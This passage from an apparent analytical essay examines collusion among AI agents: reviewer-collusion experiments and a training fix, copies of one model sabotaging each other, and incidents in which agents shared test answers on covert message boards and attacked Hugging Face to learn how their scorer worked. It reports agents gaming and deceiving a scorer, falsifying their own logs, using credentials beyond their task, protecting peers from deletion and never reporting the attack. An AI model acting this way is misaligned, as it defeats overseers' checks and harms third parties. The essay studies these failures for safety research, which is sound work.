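Once a pair had begun to collude, removing the reward often didn't stop it. Cahyono let pairs of agents play a shorter version of the game until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved each pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. The study used three models, with 15 histories from each, and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

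| After collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unsupported acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

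Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. They usually kept colluding even when they lost one part of their memory, such as their private notes or old messages.

The penalty should have been enough to stop agents that calculated their expected scores. If the other agent's work was correct with probability p, an unsupported acceptance was now worth 10p − 10 points, which is never more than zero, and a rejection was worth 10 − 10p, which is never less than zero. The agents had only four episodes to notice this, but their behaviour still differs from that of players in the folk theorem, who collude because it raises their payoffs. Designers therefore can't assume that correcting the payoffs will quickly change how agents behave. The persistence of a habit also doesn't show that colluding systems would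 find a joint gain whatever the arrangement.

Cahyono also wiped the memory of one agent in each pair. With the reward switched off, the wiped agent always refused to accept work without the complete log, so collusion ended in every run. Its partner, which kept its memory, still accepted unsupported work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The two agents had the same trained weights, so sharing weights was not enough to make the wiped agent collude. This supports Drexler's suggestion that designers restart critics after each job.

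While the reward remained in place, the newcomer soon learned to accept. Collusion formed again within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, it formed that quickly in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded within five episodes, whether one or both agents were new.

When the newcomer used a different company's model, collusion still formed again in 69 of 90 runs. The rate varied widely with the models paired. Collusion returned in 13 of 30 runs between GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, but in all 30 between DeepSeek and Gemini. Cahyono contrasts this with earlier work on Q-learners, whose collusion broke down when they met a new rival because each had adapted to one partner. A language model that treats a summary as good enough, by contrast, can apply the same standard to any rival.

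The most encouraging test removed the conflict between the rule and the reward. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs and made one agent's work faulty. Agents that had colluded before accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none of 135 for agents whose memory had been removed. The colluders had lowered their standard of evidence, but they had not joined together to cover up each other's mistakes.

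Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the study may overstate how persistent collusion is. The main results also come from a single kind of task.

### Training reviewers to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues trained the agents to behave differently under the same pressure, without changing the game's reward or the agents' memory. They added a small set of weights to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and trained those weights on 192 interactions of six episodes each.

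They first showed why a simple penalty for accepting bad work is a poor training signal. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting without evidence still pays better unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty must be about 11 at p = 0.87 and 196 at p = 0.99. A fixed penalty would therefore become less effective as the agents got better at their tasks, which is when people would be most inclined to trust them.

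In *PROVE*, the training reward depends on the evidence behind a verdict. An agent that has received the complete log earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log scores 0 for rejecting and loses 1 point for accepting. The better choice therefore no longer depends on p, and an agent can't earn the top score by rejecting everything.

After training, the share of collusive episodes on new task sequences fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents completed 86.5% of their tasks correctly, compared with 87.0% before, a difference within the range of chance. The results barely changed when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit. The effect also lasted the full ten episodes, although training had covered only six.

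A trained reviewer also rarely accepted without the log when its partner was untrained. It did so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained reviewer in the same position. Its partner kept accepting about as often as before. One reliable reviewer could therefore prevent most collusion in this game, even if the other agent's behavior doesn't change.

The trained agents received the same misleading feedback and still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule. But after such a note, they accepted work without the log only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. They also remained willing to approve good work. In a version where the messages could hold a complete log, they accepted about 92% of the time once it had arrived, as the untrained agents did. In 33% of verdicts in that version, they still accepted work without an exact copy of the log, but most of these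 acceptances followed a log that was nearly complete or differed only in format.

This method partly resembles the short-sighted training that Christiano favours, because it evaluates each verdict by the evidence available at the time. But it also rewards each private note according to the verdict in the next episode, so it isn't purely short-sighted.

The training worked because a simple text comparison could check whether the log had arrived. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover rules that require judgment about the evidence. People could use it to train a reviewer to wait for test results before approving a program, but they couldn't use a text comparison to check whether the reviewer had understood a plan too complicated for them to judge.

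### Copies with conflicting instructions

Some arguments for collusion rely on copies of a model treating one another as allies. Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting tasks by telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model.

The copies soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. They wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and some disguised their own software as a rival's. Many disabled the other agents' accounts. The copies had identical weights, but they came into conflict because their instructions gave each one a different aim.

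The outcome of the fights depended strongly on the model. Agents running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of trials. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. Business Insider reported that about 60% of those two models' trials ended by force, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*.

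Agents running on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked out their rivals before making a truce, so the trend was not simply from conflict to peace. Anthropic concludes that being more capable doesn't by itself make a model more cooperative.

These truces were not collusion. In many of them, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But an agent that can recognise a rival's aim and agree to a truce might use the same skill to reach agreements that people would dislike. The high rate for Mythos 5 is therefore reassuring about conflict but slightly worrying about collusion, at least where the agents have no reason to involve a person.

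In other tests, similarity led models to fail together rather than collude. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies of one model chose the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their scores.

Groups can also fail to use what one member knows. Anthropic gave teams of four agents a choice between two options and divided the relevant facts among them, so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong option. Teams running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Teams running on other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Somebody who saw only the votes might suspect a conspiracy, but the agent with the decisive fact had failed to mention it or to persuade the others. This is a problem for designs that rely on one well-informed critic to stop a project.

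### Plans that agents don't carry out

Most of these experiments measure what agents do, but *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measured what agents say to each other. The researchers gave teams of agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and moving patients between hospitals. Two members of a team could also write to each other on a private channel. The researchers compared those two agents' results with the other agents' and used a language model to judge whether the messages looked collusive.

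Agents sometimes planned in writing to collude, but their actions didn't carry out the plan. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". In the opposite case, two agents gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. A monitor that only reads messages would therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real problems.

The two agents gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models when they had a private channel but no instruction to favour themselves. That count alone is weak evidence, because about half the models would show an apparent advantage by chance even if the channel did nothing. When told to maximize their joint reward, the two agents gained an advantage with 15 models, and the judge found clearly more signs of collusion in the messages of 15 models. Nakamura and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra way to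 communicate.

Some agents also colluded badly. When they claimed authority over other agents or offered to trade favours, two of them sometimes chose the same task because it was the best one for each, and did much worse than if they hadn't tried to persuade anyone. Hospital coalitions succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, since other agents had fewer ways to influence the result. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion.

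Agents can also help each other without any such plan. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw agents use various tactics to save other agents from deletion, although nobody had told them to and it conflicted with their assigned tasks. A monitor that refused to report a failing agent in order to save it from deletion would be colluding in the sense that matters to its designers, even if it gained nothing.

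### What happens as models become more capable

More capable models did not consistently collude more or less than less capable ones. Luo and colleagues compared the ten models from the shared verification experiment on the same ten task sequences. The five models that completed the most tasks correctly each colluded in 68–83% of episodes, while the other five were spread between 14% (Gemma 4 31B) and 85% (Gemini 3.7 Flash). The reward in that game may be part of the reason, because the more often two agents are right, the more often the feedback contradicts an agent that follows the rule.

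None of these systems is superintelligent. The strongest theoretical arguments for collusion rely on systems that can predict one another accurately, inspect each other's code or verify binding commitments. The agents in these experiments could do little more than exchange messages and observe past behaviour, so their failures to collude are poor evidence about systems with those abilities. The collusion that did occur is also hard to extrapolate from, because in many cases it came from habits or misleading feedback that a more capable system might recognise and correct.

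The experiments are also a limited test of different kinds of minds. Nakamura and colleagues note that most of their teams used a single model, and all of Anthropic's conflicts were between copies of the same model. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Cahyono cites Aharon and colleagues' finding that models from the same family more often make the same choice when they can't communicate, which suggests that using different families helps somewhat. To find out how much difference would be enough, researchers would need to test reviewers whose training data and methods had much less in common.

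The stakes were also artificial, since the agents competed for points or imaginary profits that gave them no power after the experiment ended. The earlier example of twenty critics showed how much the size of the prize matters, and no laboratory can offer a believable chance to control the world's resources. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did. A system that wanted such a prize could report every flaw in these experiments while waiting for a real opportunity.

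## Coordination observed in real systems

AI systems have also coordinated outside the laboratory, with real money at stake and on real computer networks. Researchers have to rely on whatever records the systems left and can't rerun events with different agents or rewards. Three cases have records detailed enough to allow some measurement: petrol prices in Germany, an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026, and a little-used wiki that agents turned into a message board.

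### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, so economists can follow almost the whole market from minute to minute. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available there in about 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied what then happened to the stations' margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price).

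The price data don't show which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as changing its price more often, by smaller amounts, and sooner after a rival's change. Stations that buy software may also differ from the rest, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the economists relied on head offices' decisions to introduce the software. When a brand introduces it across the country, each of its stations becomes more likely to adopt it, for reasons that have little to do with competition on a particular road.

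Margins rose after fuel stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay, it should have raised margins at isolated stations too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. In a 2020 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28% when both stations in a pair had adopted, or a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre, and found no change when only one had. The increase took about a year to appear, as one might expect if the algorithms were slowly learning not to undercut each other.

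The pattern resembles what pricing algorithms do in laboratory games, but here real customers paid the higher prices. Assad and colleagues could see the prices but not the software. Rival stations may have bought similar programs from the same supplier, or the programs may have reacted so quickly that cutting a price no longer won many customers. Slow detection made collusion harder to sustain in the cookie game, so fast detection should make it easier, even if no algorithm has learned anything.

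### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many began exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. On 11 July, hundreds of them started breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

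The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

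These counts are fairly reliable because the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some of the record of their own actions, although METR found only small, obvious tests of this.

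Most of the agents seem to have wanted to pass their own tests. According to METR, those that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given, by accident, a task that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs have this problem. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out what the flags must be. They didn't submit them right away, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

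METR had an AI system label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. According to the labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, 25 gave an assignment from another agent as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR didn't have time to check the labels.

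METR doesn't say what the other 500 or so agents did, but its figures suggest that few refused to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, so at most about 50 stayed out. Most of the 500 had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to join. In the two days before the attack, agents on the board mostly swapped ideas for cheating, helped each other with tasks and worked on joint projects to mislead the scorer.

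Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using credentials it had no right to use, but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that vetoed the request appears to have found the credentials used in the attack.

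No agent reported the attack to a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered reporting it. Some thought that wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

A report from an agent might not have been enough either. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier round of the same behaviour. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents using the software service as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't detect the July activity until the 19th, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

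### Help without a bargain

The theories of cooperation in earlier sections explain little of what happened on the board. The agents rarely traded favours, and METR didn't notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some even risked their own tasks for the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little budget left, or that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and pressed them to run experiments that would probably end their chances of success. One agent with a large budget reasoned before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But another dropped its own risky experiment because it might fail its task and the group would learn too little.

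Training may account for some of this. OpenAI said that agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and that the main research model was trained while such a board was available to it. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Neither account establishes the cause, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. If training rewarded agents for using the board, the cooperation would be a learned habit, much like the careless reviewing in Cahyono's experiments, and different training might have prevented it.

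The group was also less effective than one might expect for its size. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so others could verify their messages. Yet one agent gave the rest only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have, but the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the week METR studied.

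### The message board on a German wiki

In September 2026, a group led by Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that it had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German site. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts spanned six weeks and carried 3,700 different names that the agents had given themselves. The agents used the posts to share test answers and ways around the limits on what they could do online.

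The researchers called their website Collusion Wiki. The collusion they describe is mostly agents pooling answers, as students might to cheat in an exam. This fits the definition used here because the cooperation is unwanted, but it doesn't require the agents to make a bargain or plan to protect one another from a checker.

The evidence that the agents came from OpenAI is strong but indirect. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of the board, probably because the company intervened. However, many other companies use Azure, and an agent can be wrong about who built it. Fortune (2026) treats the agents' origin as settled, while Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)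 says only that people believe they were OpenAI's.

The number of agents is less certain, because an agent could use several names or share one with other agents. METR could check the names on its board against the agents' transcripts, but Von Arx's group had only the agents' posts.

OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it was contacting the owners of affected sites, according to a news story carried by Euronext. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him. By then, Von Arx's group had found credible traces of agents on 23 more sites, and she warned that all such estimates were incomplete.

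Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, infers from the two incidents that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that this could help the agents develop goals their developers didn't intend. His prediction is plausible, but two incidents at one company, discovered within weeks of each other, can't establish a trend. People are also looking much harder for such boards than a few months ago.

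### Comparing the three cases

| | Petrol stations | Hugging Face attack | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Two or three rivals in each of the smallest markets | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack | 3,700 names, but an unknown number of agents |
| **Similarity** | Often different brands; the software is unknown | About 95% one model, 5% another from the same company | Probably one company's agents; the models are unknown |
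| **Channel** | Public prices | An unauthorised board for messages and files | A public website |
| **Objectives** | Each station's own profit, partly at its rivals' expense | Each agent's own test result, at no other agent's expense | Each agent's own test result, apparently at no other agent's expense |

The agents in the Hugging Face case averaged about 58 messages and files each. The wiki had about five posts per name, so most agents probably used it more as a noticeboard than as a place to organise joint work. The petrol stations could communicate only through their prices, but with so few rivals to watch, that may have been enough for them to coordinate.

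Only the petrol stations had conflicting interests, since each could gain customers by undercutting another. Their case shows that competition for customers doesn't prevent collusion when someone outside the group can be made to pay. But the stations all wanted profit, and higher prices could benefit them all. An AI planner and a reviewer rewarded for finding the planner's mistakes would have much less to gain from colluding.

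The agents on the two boards lost nothing when another agent passed its test. Sharing an answer took only a little time, so they had little to gain by holding back. OpenAI could have given them competing interests by grading them on a curve. If only the top tenth could pass, each answer an agent shared would have reduced its own chance of passing. Nobody knows whether these agents would then have stopped sharing, but their willingness to risk their own tasks suggests that some might have continued.

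### Evidence about systems with different objectives

The Hugging Face incident is roughly what Drexler's conditions predict. There were many agents, but nearly all ran on one model, they could communicate freely, and every discovery helped even if some agents refused to contribute. The incident therefore doesn't refute his claim that designers can prevent collusion, but it shows how much can depend on a single condition. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, and once they could exchange messages, they also had a shared memory and knew about one another. One agent wrote up its research for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work could continue after the first agent's run ended. Drexler had answered one objection by saying that a breach might disable only one of his six mechanisms, but this breach disabled at least three.

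The lack of informers is harder to interpret. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1-in-400 chance of alerting a person, there would have been only about a 5% chance that none of them did. But agents running on the same model are not independent, as Drexler's critics had said of copies. No one had given these agents the job of reporting, a reward for it or an obvious way to do it, either. Their silence is good evidence that designers shouldn't expect unprompted reports, but much weaker evidence about how a reviewer trained to report would behave.

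Similarity may have helped the agents work together. METR noticed that they often understood terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context, and suggests this was because they were similar models doing similar tasks. Agents built by different companies might find it harder to understand each other, though METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

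The 90% participation rate among agents on the board may also not hold for all the agents OpenAI had launched. Those on the board were a small minority (at most 6%, if 20,000 were launched), and many had found it while looking for a way to cheat. METR couldn't test this or rerun the events with a reporting channel, a different reward or a few agents of another kind, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and the investigators had no access to it.

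One part of the investigation was closer to an AI reviewer checking another system's work. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of computing credit. These reviewers had a different objective from the agents they reviewed, although some of those agents had run on the same model. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the change had been approved on the message board.

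METR noticed no reviewer lying, but it couldn't rule it out. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The reviewers also made many ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking data, so their charitable readings may reflect poor judgment more than a tendency to protect other agents. Giving the same transcripts to models from several other companies would help separate these explanations, unless those models made the same mistakes.

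## The assumptions a proof of robust collusion would need

Experiments and real incidents cover only a few arrangements, so they can't establish a claim about all of them. Proving such a claim would take the explicit argument that Christiano found missing in *On heterogeneous objectives*, and we can work out roughly what premises that argument would need.

### A draft theorem

The claim might read: for every set of systems above some level of capability, and every arrangement that designers could build, the systems follow a joint policy that their overseers would reject. In symbols, there is a level c such that

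π(S, D) ∈ R for every D in F and every S with capability of at least c.

Here F is the set of arrangements designers could build, D is one of them, S is the set of systems in D, π is the joint policy those systems follow, and R is the set of joint policies the overseers would reject.

S should include only systems that developers could produce. If S could be any possible set of systems, the theorem would be false, because some possible set of twenty superintelligences would all cooperate with humanity, as Yudkowsky granted. F should include only useful arrangements, because systems can't collude if they are never switched on. Capability has to mean skill at the assigned work. If it included skill at cooperating against people, the theorem would be partly true by definition.

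R is the hardest term to define, because game theory describes players and payoffs but not what an overseer wants. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like*, a forum post written after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, argues that collusion has no structure that distinguishes it from other cooperation. When a monitor reports a hacking agent to a person, the monitor and the person are cooperating against the agent. One commenter answered that collusion is a secret agreement. The reply was that OpenAI's agents had rarely tried to hide from people, yet almost everyone described them as colluding.

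R also shouldn't be too broad. The reviewers who accepted correct work without the complete log broke a rule but did little harm. If R contained every rule violation, the theorem might be true but hardly matter. The policies that matter for AI safety are those that let through something the overseers would have stopped if they had understood it.

Christiano has suggested a more general question that doesn't mention agents. If engineers optimize X for purpose A, and X affects Y, then Y will tend to be optimized for A as well. He asks whether, in a system where engineers optimize many parts for A and many others for B, the remaining parts will generally end up optimized for some combination of the two. In a self-driving car, for example, the vision system might distort its output in ways that earn the control system a higher score. A theorem of this kind would greatly strengthen the pessimists'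 case, because it wouldn't depend on the parts having plans or desires. But Christiano didn't know how to state the question precisely, let alone answer it.

### Nine premises

A proof about agents could start from these premises:

1. The systems care about outcomes beyond their assigned task.
2. A joint gain exists.
3. Each system knows enough about the others and about its own situation to recognise the gain.
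4. The systems have a channel through which to coordinate, or reason so similarly that they need none.
5. They can enforce an agreement, or verify that the others will keep it.
6. They settle on one agreement among the many available.
7. Every system that could expose the plan joins it.
8. Colluding is better for each system than any deal that people could offer.
9. No feasible training or design makes any of the first eight premises false.

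If the first eight premises hold in an arrangement, systems that act on their preferences will collude in it. The ninth premise extends this conclusion to every arrangement, so the proof depends mostly on it.

Collusion can also happen when some of these premises are false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely bargained, and the loan model learned to exploit a frozen partner that gained nothing. So even when a counterexample shows that the proof fails without a premise, removing that premise may not prevent collusion.

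### What the systems want

A reviewer that only minimizes its immediate loss has no aims beyond the task. By the regret argument, it reports a flaw even when staying silent would bring it higher scores later. Even if it could communicate perfectly with the planner and verify every promise, it would have no reason to use either ability to collude.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that such systems are what developers should expect by default. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so every animal's intelligence developed to help it stay alive. Developers select parameters, model designs and training procedures for task performance, and the training objective doesn't reward a system for persisting. Drexler also points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with almost any final goal will seek resources and try to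 preserve themselves applies only to systems that pursue a final goal. Even reinforcement learning needn't produce such a system, because a system can learn to win a game without learning to want to play it.

In a footnote, Drexler lists ways goals could still arise: reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment, imitation of the people in the training text, designs that maintain goals over time, and economic pressure. He regards these as risks of particular designs, which developers can address, and not as consequences of intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who infers goals from capability alone, but it is less reassuring about current practice, since developers routinely use reinforcement learning and train models on human writing.

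The first premise may also be stronger than a proof requires. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted only to pass their own tests, which was their assigned task. A proof may need only that each system wants something the others can help it get by means the overseers would reject. This weaker condition is easier to meet and harder for designers to prevent.

The premise that a joint gain exists fails when two systems have exactly opposed goals. Suppose system A values each outcome x at u(x) and system B values it at −u(x). If both preferred x to another outcome y, then u(x) would have to be both greater and less than u(y), which is impossible.

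Directly opposed objectives rule out collusion only when there are just two systems. Suppose three systems must divide 6 points. They could take 2 each, but A and B do better by taking 3 each and leaving C with nothing. Because the total is fixed, no deal benefits all three, but two can still collude against the third. Designers who combine Drexler's conditions of large numbers and opposed objectives must therefore check every group that could do damage, not just the whole set.

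The premise about human offers fails for a system that is easy to satisfy. Suppose a system wants to complete 1,000 more calculations and gets nothing from any beyond that. If people let it do so, it would gain nothing more from controlling half the universe. But it would still prefer a takeover if it thought people were 99% likely to keep their promise and the takeover was 99.9% likely to succeed. A modest goal therefore prevents collusion only if people are at least as likely to keep their promise as the takeover is to succeed.

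### What the systems know and can agree on

Drexler's isolated single queries are a counterexample to the premise about knowledge, because the system can't tell whether a question is real or a test. Suppose a deceptive answer gains the system 10 points if the question is real and loses it 10 if the question is a test. The system then expects to gain from deception only if it thinks more than half of such questions are real. For a gain g and a loss l, tests deter deception if they make up more than g/(g + l) of the questions. If the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 10, that share is about 99%, so the designers would have to run roughly a hundred tests for every real question.

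The tests also have to be convincing. People may not be able to invent a flawed design for a machine they don't know how to build, though they can easily do so for a bridge. A superintelligence that received a complete and nearly correct design for such a machine might reasonably conclude that the question was real and not a test.

A system that understands its situation may still be unable to coordinate with another. Suppose a planner wants a reviewer to ignore one harmful flaw, and the reviewer must keep reporting ordinary flaws to stay credible. The planner has to mark the harmful flaw so that the reviewer can tell it apart. If 100 marks would work equally well and the two systems have never communicated, the reviewer has a 1% chance of looking for the right one. But if similar training leads both to favour the same mark, and each chooses it 60% of the time, they match about 36% of the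 time. A very capable reviewer might not need a mark, because it could recognise which flaw was deliberate.

The checkers' one-round game is a counterexample to the premise about enforcement. Even if both systems promise to stay silent, each gains by reporting, unless they can read each other's code or reason as if their choices were linked. Systems that reason alike can therefore collude without a communication channel or enforcement, which makes copies of the same system a particularly poor choice for checking each other.

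In the thread with Yudkowsky, the sceptic suggested that AGIs might use zero-knowledge proofs to establish facts about their goals. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A system could use one to show that the program it was running had a certain property while keeping the program secret. But someone must first define the property precisely in terms of the program, and nobody knows how to do this for "wants to keep its promises" in a large neural network. The sceptic saw the technique as a reason for hope, because systems that cared about people could use it to find one another.

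Systems with all these advantages could still disagree about which deal to make, like the two that together claimed 117 units out of 100. A coin flip would settle the disagreement, unless either system had already committed to refusing one.

### One honest critic

The assumption that every potential informer joins has the best-developed counterexample, because computer scientists have proved that a weak client can get the right answer from powerful helpers if just one of them is honest. *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchain systems, describes an established technique for this called refereed delegation. A client asks two servers to run a computation that is too long for it to run itself. If their answers agree, the client accepts the result. If they differ, it asks both for the state of the computation halfway through. If those states match, the dispute is about the second half, and otherwise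 it is about the first. The client keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, then runs that step itself to see which server was wrong.

For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion. In each round, the servers also send a short fingerprint of the state they claim, so they can't claim a different state later. The client never has to understand the whole computation.

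*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the idea to judging AI models. In its example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. Without help, the researcher would need on the order of 10,000 such checks to estimate the models' error rates to within 1 percentage point.

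If one of two powerful helpers is honest, the researcher needs at most one check, even without knowing beforehand which one it is. The researcher chooses the sample of proteins, then asks both helpers for each model's predictions and the true results. If the helpers disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value and believes whichever helper was right about it. Because one helper is always honest, the one caught in an error must be the dishonest one.

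Canetti and colleagues also cover the harder case in which both models are almost always right. In the simplest setting, the learner can still, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most, say, 10% higher than the better model's. It again makes only one check, whereas with a single untrusted helper it would have to check almost every possible case.

These proofs have clearly stated assumptions, so they are a good standard for both sides of the dispute about collusion. They show that a weak overseer can sometimes get reliable answers from much stronger systems that it doesn't trust. But they assume that one helper is honest. If both tell the same lie, the client in refereed delegation accepts it, and the researcher never makes the one check. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the guarantees often seem to hold when both helpers are strategic and have opposed goals, though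 their theorem doesn't cover this case.

Random checks of agreed answers would help a little. If the helpers gave the same false answer for 1% of the proteins, 50 random checks would have about a 40% chance of finding a lie. The overseer must also be able to settle a disputed point correctly, which is easy for one step of a computation but may be impossible for one step of a superintelligent plan. In the hardest setting, the helpers' work may also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Canetti and colleagues show that no fully general method can avoid this.

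### Whether any design could work

The last premise is that no feasible training or design makes the others false. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like* offers some support for it. Developers train agents to work together on coding projects too large for any one of them, and the post argues that it is hard to teach this ability without also teaching the ability to collude, because wanted and unwanted cooperation have much the same structure.

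But the post also distinguishes a system's ability to collude from its inclination to do so. It argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were strongly inclined to work together, but that very simple measures would have stopped them. The commenter who defined collusion as secret agreement thought developers could probably use current methods to train models to avoid it, if they accepted the drawbacks. For example, a model might refuse to help a user with any hacking because it would treat this as colluding against the target's owner.

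Christiano doubts that collusion would be so hard to remove. Designers would see a tendency to collude as a flaw, so it could only enter as a by-product of something they wanted. He asks what they would want that has this effect, and why the tendency would appear in unknown future methods and be impossible to fix. One answer is the teamwork training that the forum post describes, though that is a reason to expect collusion to be difficult to remove, not impossible.

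In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also criticises Yudkowsky for readily accepting that future AI systems will find some way to cause trouble, while being much less willing to accept that future researchers will find some way to prevent it. The two possibilities aren't quite symmetrical. The premise is that for every design there is a strategy that defeats it, while Drexler needs one design that no available strategy defeats. The designers choose first, and the systems can then look for a weakness. Intelligence helps them find an existing weakness but can't create one, just as a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child could only draw.

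Nobody knows whether preventing collusion is more like noughts and crosses, where a weaker player can always force a draw, or like chess, where the stronger player nearly always finds a way to win. Idowu and colleagues observe that researchers lack a systematic understanding of how to adapt human anti-collusion measures to AI. Since so few people have looked for a proven design, the lack of one is only weak evidence that none exists.

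### What greater capability changes

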